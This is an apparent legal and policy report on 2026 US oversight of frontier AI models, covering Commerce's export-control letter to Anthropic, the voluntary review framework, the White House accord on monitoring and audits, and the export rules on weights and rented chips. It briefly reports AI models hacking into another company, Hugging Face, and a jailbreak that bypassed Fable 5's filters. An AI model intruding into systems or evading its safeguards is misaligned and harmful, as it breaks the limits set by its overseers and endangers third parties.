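OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate that involved no threat. Government testers might find weaknesses its own staff had missed, and the company wanted to influence a framework that officials were still designing. Some developers would probably take part for these reasons alone. But the review was barely voluntary for a developer with a model at about the level of Mythos, which had to weigh a short delay on negotiated terms against the risk of a worldwide shutdown.

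### Did the government treat the two companies alike?

The administration official who named Mythos as the threshold in June implied that the government did not plan similar controls on other companies' models unless one of them reached Mythos's level.

Sol was arguably such a model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it comparable to Mythos, and OpenAI's own ExploitBench result supports the comparison. Officials intervened when OpenAI developed it, so they were willing to restrain companies besides Anthropic.

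Anthropic faced a much harsher measure, a binding order that took away a product already in use and covered the company's own foreign employees. OpenAI only had to delay a launch, and the reports mention no restriction on its staff.

A specific safeguard failure could explain much of this difference. Amazon had told officials about a way to bypass Fable 5's filters, and they had no comparable report about GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was also already public, so the government could no longer ask for a cautious launch. If this explanation is right, officials had to stop Fable 5 because they believed attackers could misuse it that night, but they had time to test OpenAI's model.

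The other explanation is the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Officials who already distrusted the company may have been quicker to send a legal order to it than to a rival. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and the government took no reported action against GPT-5.5, which lends this explanation some support. But if officials were right that the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, GPT-5.5 was not a fair comparison.

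The dispute cannot explain why officials also restrained OpenAI, which was not involved in it. The government probably decided whether to step in based on how capable the models were. The reported jailbreak and the timing are enough to explain why it acted more forcefully against Anthropic, though hostility could also have contributed. There would be better evidence of whether it did if officials had to respond to a similar jailbreak of a public OpenAI model as capable as Mythos.

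### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials presented the final version to companies that month but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even the participants were essentially relying on memory. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

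Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review. Companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out.

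The framework requires some security for model weights during the 30-day review. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. The published account does not specify whether these employees work for the developer or the government. These measures would make theft harder during the review, but a thief could wait until it ended, since the reported terms include no security requirements after that.

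Like the January 2025 rule, the framework exempts open models, and under its terms it cannot be interpreted as restricting them after release. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its weights, and the framework does not cover Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

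The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. This omission was conspicuous because OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models (Fortune, 2026).

### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

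Each signatory promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass audits against quite different standards. The January 2025 rule had at least required a federally accredited assessor who worked from a published catalogue of controls.

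None of the four layers specifically requires protection of the weights against theft, and none lets the government decide whether a model can be released or licensed for export. The auditor reports to the company's board, and officials who doubted a model's safeguards would not have to accept the auditor's findings. A good audit might still help a developer answer an is-informed letter, particularly if the dispute concerned safeguards the auditor had tested.

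The accord is not legally enforceable, but breaking it could have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators or private parties could accuse a signatory of unfair or deceptive practices. It adds that customers could write the commitments into contracts, and that courts and insurers might treat them as the industry's standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

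Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. Fortune (2026) reports that some in Congress want to go further, and that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. For now, the accord's new deadlines apply to audits and internal controls, and developers still have no published procedure for finding out whether the government will object to a new model's release.

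## Whether export law can reach models and access to them

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...". According to S&P Global (2026), he meant companies that do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. BIS had just used one such tool, the is-informed letter, against Anthropic. Lawyers doubt that export law allows what that letter did. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the letter an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws because it targeted the mere use of a model.

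### The two grounds Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, so a model that finds unknown flaws in software does not qualify just because it sounds like an emerging technology. Lutnick did not identify that other item, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out on Mondaq. The word "models" in the EAR's definition dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI.

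Section 4817(b)(2)(B) also requires an interagency process and public notice. In their letter of 18 June, the four Members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed both before it identified the models as an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce could invoke section 4817 without following the section's procedure. Commerce could argue that an interim control is meant to come before the full process, though Kessler's reported testimony does not include that argument.

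Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports, reexports or transfers of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This ground fits the government's stated fear better, since a foreign intelligence service would want a model with Mythos's hacking abilities.

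The order's scope is harder to justify. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of nationality or occupation. The government could argue that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because Chinese intelligence officers can open accounts anywhere under false names. But they could also pose as Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

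Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to act by letter but is tied to certain countries. Section 4817 has no such limit but sets its own procedure. A worldwide order issued without that procedure therefore depends on a generous reading of at least one of these sections.

### Whether using a model exports it

Both grounds cover only exports, reexports and transfers. If providing access to a hosted model involves none of these, Commerce cannot use either ground to block a customer's access, however dangerous the model is.

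Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS took the position that using software in the cloud is not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The reasoning is that a provider of computing capacity sells a service. Fable 5's customers were in much the same position as a firm in Lyon that runs an engineering simulation on a server in Ohio and receives the results, while the program stays in Ohio.

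For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of the model.

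Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation if they send it a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do with a lot of work, and notes that the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is imperfect, because distillation may be easier and a partial copy of a model can be useful. But the risk of distillation would at most justify restricting customers who send that many questions, and the letter also covered people who send few, such as a student who asked Fable 5 for a recipe.

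Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for building an attack might qualify, and a chatbot certainly releases its answers to the user. However, Lutnick's letter named two models and did not mention any category of answer. Rozenshtein thought that a ban on all foreign use would require Commerce to show that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, which the two sides disputed. On this theory, access safeguards would affect whether BIS has the power to act, because ordinary customers receive nothing that needs a licence if the filters reliably block controlled information.

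In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. The bill is some evidence of this, but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a sanctions statute that covers a wider range of transactions than ECRA. Commerce cannot simply use that authority. Unlike ECRA, IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

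Commerce has a better case for controlling the weights themselves. Giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay. An order barring Anthropic from giving the weights to foreign engineers without a licence would therefore be easier to defend. But an engineer who only types questions into Fable 5 receives no more technology than a customer does.

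The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR's exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This conflicts with the rest of its argument. If using Fable 5 does not release the model, then letting millions of people use it does not publish the model either.

The sentence Bloomberg News quoted from the letter requires a licence to export or transfer the models but does not mention access. Anthropic could therefore have kept the models online and argued that its customers' use needed no licence. But Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and few companies would risk those to test a legal argument.

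### Why Commerce did not use the control list

The January 2025 entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, was still on the control list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although many accounts suggest otherwise. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on returning to office, and the essay in Harvard Law Review states that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. BIS did announce a "rescission" in a press release on 13 May 2025 and said that it would not enforce the rule. But a press release does not amend the EAR, and BIS formally removed the entry only in November 2026, about 18 months later.

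The essay cites the supposed rescission as the reason Commerce was unlikely to have used the control list. Commerce has not explained its choice, but the rule's contents suggest better reasons. ECCN 4E091 controlled weights but not API access, so enforcing it would not have cut off ordinary customers from Fable 5. It would not have cut off Anthropic's foreign staff either, because the rule exempted permanent employees.

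Enforcing the entry would also have affected other developers with closed models above the threshold, which might have needed licences for copies they had sent abroad while relying on BIS's promise. It would have revived part of a rule that the administration had accused of stifling American innovation. Lutnick could instead restrict a single company the same evening by sending it a letter.

IAPP suggests that export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and that the letter singled out foreigners because export law works that way, not because officials wanted to cut off Europe. This fits the US official's account that Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone. If so, Commerce used a law about foreigners to address a danger that had little to do with nationality.

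Mayer Brown proposes a middle course in which BIS could use a holding category on the control list, ECCN 0Y521, to publish a control on models with specified technical characteristics. Other developers could then see what level of capability concerned the government. But BIS would first have to decide on those characteristics, and as of June the government had not published any.

### Are weights speech?

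Even if ECRA authorises a control on models, the First Amendment's protection of free speech may limit it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts a 1990s dispute over export licences that lawyers on both sides of this debate draw on. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program, and the department refused. A federal appeals court ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then settled, so the opinion has no legal force.

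Two other appeals courts later agreed that source code can be speech. One of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Such an order is easier to justify if it targets what a program does and affects expression only incidentally.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech because they work as instructions to a machine. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert cannot read billions of weights. Distributing weights might still teach people something about the model, but Rozenshtein thinks this is not enough to make them speech. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein makes an exception for someone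 who distributes weights to send a message, such as a protest against AI regulation.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extend the argument to safety laws in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because of the dangerous things a model can do, without targeting any idea. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think courts are unlikely to protect weights, which they compare to object code. But they expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them.

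Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He regards the algorithms as instructions and the weights as data that represent a large body of human speech. Developers choose that speech and decide how much influence each part should have, which he compares to an editor's judgement. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech can itself be expressive. Paradis concludes that rules on language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

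Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, since they cannot read the etched surface of a CD either. The comparison is imperfect because a CD player reproduces what someone recorded, while a model can produce sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive. His better example is a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The developer's choice of training material affects the views in the model's answers, even if nobody could find those views by reading the weights.

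The two sides are closer on what the government could do in practice. Paradis acknowledges that national security rules sometimes survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations without proving that those organisations were about to attack the United States. BIS could make a similar argument for stopping a terrorist group from obtaining a dangerous model's weights, but would have a harder time justifying a block on their export to a bank in Mumbai.

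Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Such a regime would be more likely to survive however the courts eventually decide the question.

The debate is mostly about transferring weights, whereas Lutnick's letter stopped people from using a model. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models. He compares them to video games, whose sale the government could not ban even though their object code is not speech. He thinks people seldom need the weights to exercise this right, since most use models in the cloud. But the letter led Anthropic to withdraw cloud access to the model. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text produced with a model as the user's own speech.

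The letter therefore raises a free-speech problem for users that the 2025 rule largely avoided. Foreigners abroad may have no First Amendment claim of their own, and the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. The government could argue that Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. That argument would be less convincing if officials intended the worldwide shutdown from the start.

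### Testing a presumption of denial

A licence requirement for speech is a "prior restraint" because people need permission before they speak. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for such a scheme, drawn from Supreme Court cases about permits for marches, adult businesses and films: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The summary page for their work, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), describes it as a starting point by a mentored researcher, but the safeguards come from established cases.

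The table applies them to the two American attempts to license models.

| Safeguard | Presumption of denial in the January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | A numerical threshold for control, but no published test for overcoming the presumption | None published |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, but the clock can stop | No deadline reported; Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days |
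| Judicial review | Limited by statute | Limited by statute |
| Government must justify refusal | No, the applicant must justify approval | No presumption reported; Anthropic had to satisfy officials |

Section 4821 of ECRA limits judicial review by exempting BIS's export decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still claim that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle much more to get a judge to examine whether BIS weighed the evidence reasonably. If officials wrongly judged a recipient's data centre insecure, for example, the applicant could appeal within Commerce but might never get a court to review that finding.

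A presumption of denial conflicts most directly with the fourth safeguard. Suppose officials review an Indian company with a well-protected data centre and find no sign that it would pass on the weights, but still can't be sure it wouldn't. Under the presumption, they would refuse the licence. If the government had to justify refusal, it would need a specific reason, such as evidence that the company's owners work with a foreign military. BIS must give reasons when it intends to deny a licence, but it could simply say that the applicant had not overcome the presumption.

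These failings matter constitutionally only if a court decides that the scheme restricts speech. Even then, the government would not need the safeguards for a content-neutral rule that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. The 2025 rule can fairly be described as content-neutral, because its threshold depends on the number of training operations, whatever the model is trained to say. However, a ban on sending weights to certain companies does more than regulate timing or place. The case for calling the June letter content-neutral is weaker, because officials were reacting to particular answers about software flaws.

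BIS could provide most of Mark and Scher's safeguards without approving every application. It could publish a security standard, set a fixed deadline, and require officials to give a specific reason for refusing any application whose recipient meets the standard. Congress would probably have to provide fuller judicial review. The disadvantage is that officials could no longer refuse an application merely because they were unsure, as the presumption was meant to allow. But they would need only evidence of a serious risk that the recipient would leak the weights, not proof that it would.

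### Challenges in court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June letter in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, that using a hosted model is not a release of technology, and that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials.

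Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, and no published report describes a ruling in the case. The government could ask the judge to dismiss it as moot, since there is no longer an order to vacate. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct but could easily resume it.

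In a related case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishment and retaliation. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI use, and that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

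Lin's ruling does not address export law or whether using a model is an export. It could still help a developer that receives an is-informed letter after criticising the government, if the developer can show that officials sent the letter as punishment. Anthropic would have found this harder to show for the June letter, because officials could cite Amazon's warning as a separate reason for sending it.

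## The November 2026 repeal and the controls that remain

The January 2025 control on model weights stayed in the EAR for 18 months after BIS promised not to enforce it. During that time, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. BIS removed the control on 19 November 2026 in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect at once, but BIS may revise it after accepting comments. It is mostly about chips and limits how much computing power data centres abroad can provide to Chinese companies. It leaves the control list without an entry for frontier model weights.

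### What BIS removed

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule that extended American law to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. It also removed License Exception AIA and a separate exception for small amounts of computing power, along with the Data Center Validated End User programme. That programme began in October 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS did more than undo that rule.

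BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology therefore remains subject to American export law wherever it goes, but the weights a French laboratory trains on it do not.

In its summary of the new rule, BIS says that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and is now formalising the decision it announced in May 2025. BIS does not mention model weights there, and neither did John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, when he welcomed the new rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The repeal is therefore poor evidence that officials had come to regard frontier weights as safe to export. Five months earlier, Commerce had treated a foreigner's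 typed questions to Fable 5 as requiring a licence.

### A licence for rented computing power

American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever it wanted to use them. But such a company could apparently rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips because companies built data centres in those four countries to serve Chinese customers.

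BIS responded with a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

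TPP measures a chip's maximum speed. BIS calculates it by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. BIS includes the length because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost 16,000. Dividing 12 million by that gives just over 750 chips, in line with the TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

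Frontier developers train on clusters far larger than 750 H100s. Even at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, that many chips would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the January 2025 control started to apply. The chip threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale training cluster abroad without a licence.

It is much less of an obstacle to running a model that already exists, although BIS wanted to limit that too. Holding a trillion-parameter model in memory, at two bytes per parameter, takes at least 25 H100s. Someone who had stolen the weights could run perhaps two dozen copies on rented chips and stay under the threshold.

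BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is less strict than the AI Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial for sending weights to the same companies. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

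### Customers who train models for someone else

The words "to or for" matter a good deal to AI developers. Suppose a Malaysian startup rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The data centre is providing computing power *for* the Shanghai company, even though the startup is not a restricted company and the Shanghai company never touches the chips. Anyone who knowingly ships chips to the data centre for that purpose therefore needs a licence.

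The Shanghai company could not get around this by splitting the work between two sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads. If a data centre abroad starts to provide this much computing power to restricted companies, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if the chips arrived years earlier for an innocent purpose. Exporters must warn buyers of this when they ship the chips.

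However, section 744.24 controls the chips, not the model trained on them. If the Malaysian startup trained the model for its own use and sold a copy to the Shanghai company a year later, it probably did not use the chips "for" that company. The foreign direct product rule for weights would have covered the sale, but BIS has repealed it.

Chips in the United States also seem to fall outside the new section, because BIS wrote it for exports to data centres overseas. A Chinese company's subsidiary could rent a cluster in Texas, train a model and send the weights to China. In January 2025 BIS told American cloud providers to treat such a customer as a red flag, but the warning concerned exports of models covered by ECCN 4E091, and no models are covered by it any longer.

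A May 2025 BIS policy statement on chips used to train AI models may still apply. In it, BIS warned companies that training a model for a customer from Country Group D:5 could require a licence if the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the statement among the documents that accompanied the non-enforcement announcement. In mid-2026, Baker McKenzie was still advising data-centre operators to take account of it.

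### From security audits to customer records

An exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must now collect information about the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or individuals from Country Group D:5 or Macau own or control them, directly or indirectly. The exporter also needs to know how much computing power those customers use, or it cannot tell whether the data centre is above the threshold.

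If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag that it must resolve before it ships. An exporter that shipped anyway would have a weak defence, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The red flag does not quite create a presumption of knowledge.

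This is quite different from the evidence that BIS wanted in January 2025, when companies that stored weights under License Exception AIA had to meet federal security controls, limit the rate at which data could leave, and vet their staff. A data centre with poor security would now pass if its customers were acceptable, while one with excellent security would still be in trouble if it rented 1,000 H100s to a shell company with owners in Shenzhen.

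Customer checks can also be a form of security. According to BIS, the terms it set in January 2026 for selling some advanced chips to China required recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These measures protect computing power from unauthorised users, but they do little to stop an intruder from copying model weights.

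No security standard for weights remains in the EAR. The January 2025 security conditions applied to companies that used License Exception AIA or held validated end-user status, and BIS has abolished both. The security test for validated end users was still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations in August 2026. Outside export law, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly protects weights only during its 30-day review.

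### Doubts about the new rule

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and a significant exception to its earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute to restrict remote access.

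The rule still has a stronger legal basis than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which concerned models that stayed on their developer's servers. The chips in a Malaysian data centre either left the United States or came under American law in some other way, and BIS can treat a change in their use as an in-country transfer. BIS's argument is weakest where an operator sells time on the same chips to a new customer, which looks much more like a service than a transfer.

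BIS also claims that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025 could therefore face penalties for conduct they had good reason to think lawful.

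Some officials may not have wanted the rule. In an unusual announcement, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the 12-million threshold and the method of adding up capacity. A comment could also ask BIS to restore some control on weights, though BIS invited comments on its "revisions and additions", and few companies have a reason to ask. In late November, BIS's page on the rule, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, showed no amendment.

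### What can still restrict an export of weights

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR. With their own entry gone, the weights of a general-purpose model most likely belong to EAR99, the category for items that no entry on the control list describes. A model built for a special purpose, such as designing a listed weapon component, might match another entry. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a licence, but several restrictions remain:

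- **Embargoes.** Exports of almost anything to Cuba, Iran or North Korea need government permission.
- **The Entity List.** Exporters generally need a licence to send even EAR99 items to a company on this list.
- **Weapons uses.** The catch-all rules on missiles and weapons of mass destruction cover EAR99 items too.
- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22, which Lutnick cited against Anthropic, still applies.
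- **Sanctions.** The Treasury forbids Americans to do business with the people and companies on its own lists, whatever the item.
- **Is-informed letters.** BIS can still send one to any developer.

For China, the restriction on ordinary military users in section 744.21 applies only to the items in a supplement to Part 744, which CustomsMobile lists separately from the rule on military intelligence. EAR99 weights are probably not among those items. BIS might therefore have to send a letter to stop a developer from supplying a Chinese army unit, unless the unit is on the Entity List or falls under one of the other restrictions.

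A recipient's ownership may also matter. BIS had extended its end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change until 9 November 2026. An exporter now has to check whether the suspension has lapsed before relying on the recipient itself not being listed.

None of these restrictions depends on how well the recipient protects the weights, but poor security could still matter indirectly. A developer that knew a foreign intelligence service had access to a data centre's network would struggle to claim that it did not know who would receive the weights. BIS could also cite a badly protected facility as a diversion risk in a letter. But the developer would have no published standard for judging beforehand whether the facility was secure enough.

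### Placing a copy abroad today

An American developer may want to use a data centre in São Paulo to store a copy of a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations. It no longer has to count training operations, compare its model with the best published one or hire an assessor for the data centre. It checks the data centre's owner, and anyone else who will handle the weights, against the government's lists. If it finds no match, knows of no prohibited use and has received no letter from BIS, it can copy the weights without notifying anyone.

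Exporting chips could involve more paperwork than exporting a model. In the November rule, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so a US developer could still send chips to its own data centre there without a licence.

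If the developer built more capacity in São Paulo than it needed, it could not rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a licence. It is less clear whether answering a Chinese company's questions through an API also counts as remote access, since the customer then uses the chips indirectly. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "remote access" and that the term usually means renting capacity. In any case, few API customers would need 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, at once.

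The table compares the two sets of rules for the same model. The last column assumes that the weights are EAR99 and that BIS has not sent the developer a letter.

| Recipient of the weights | January 2025 rule, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own secure data centre in Brazil | License exception | No licence needed |
| Developer's own badly secured data centre in Brazil | Licence needed | No licence needed |
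| Brazilian bank, in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No licence needed |
| Chinese retailer on no government list | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Probably no licence needed |
| Chinese military-intelligence agency | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed |

The fourth row is startling because an American company needs a licence to send a Chinese retailer a single H100, but could probably send the same retailer the weights of a frontier model without one. The leading developers have strong commercial reasons not to do so, and one that tried could expect a prompt letter from BIS if officials heard of the plan before the developer sent the weights.

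### Europe, Britain and China

In 2025, the export control lists of the European Union and the United Kingdom covered quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, but neither had an entry for model weights. The EU and the UK also had catch-all rules, under which an unlisted item can need a licence if it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, to military equipment. A European or British government could use these rules to stop a particular export of weights.

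China restricts technology exports through a separate catalogue. In 2020 it added speech recognition and personalised recommendations, which many observers connected with the proposed sale of TikTok. Weights for such systems might fall under the catalogue, but it had no general entry for the weights of large AI models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot have published their models' weights for anyone to download.

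In January 2025, BIS tried to fill such gaps with its foreign direct product rule for weights. Without that rule, a French laboratory that wants to send its weights to a Brazilian bank mainly has to consider French and European law and would ordinarily need no licence.

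## How the rules fall on large laboratories and smaller developers

Large laboratories usually have better security than start-ups, and the ones American officials dealt with in 2026 were American. But size, good security and an American headquarters do not always go together. A company with 30 employees in Singapore might keep its weights on a carefully guarded server while a company with 3,000 in California leaves a copy on a laptop. Under the January 2025 rule, the Californian company would still have had the better position because of where it was based.

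### What each measure tested

| Measure | Size | Security | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 control on weights | Only through the computation used in training | Weight security at the receiving facility | The recipient's and its ultimate parent's |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Not used | Access safeguards and vetting of users | Users' nationality at first, then a list of American organisations |
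| Voluntary review of new models | Not used; officials test hacking ability | Protection of the model during the review | No test reported |
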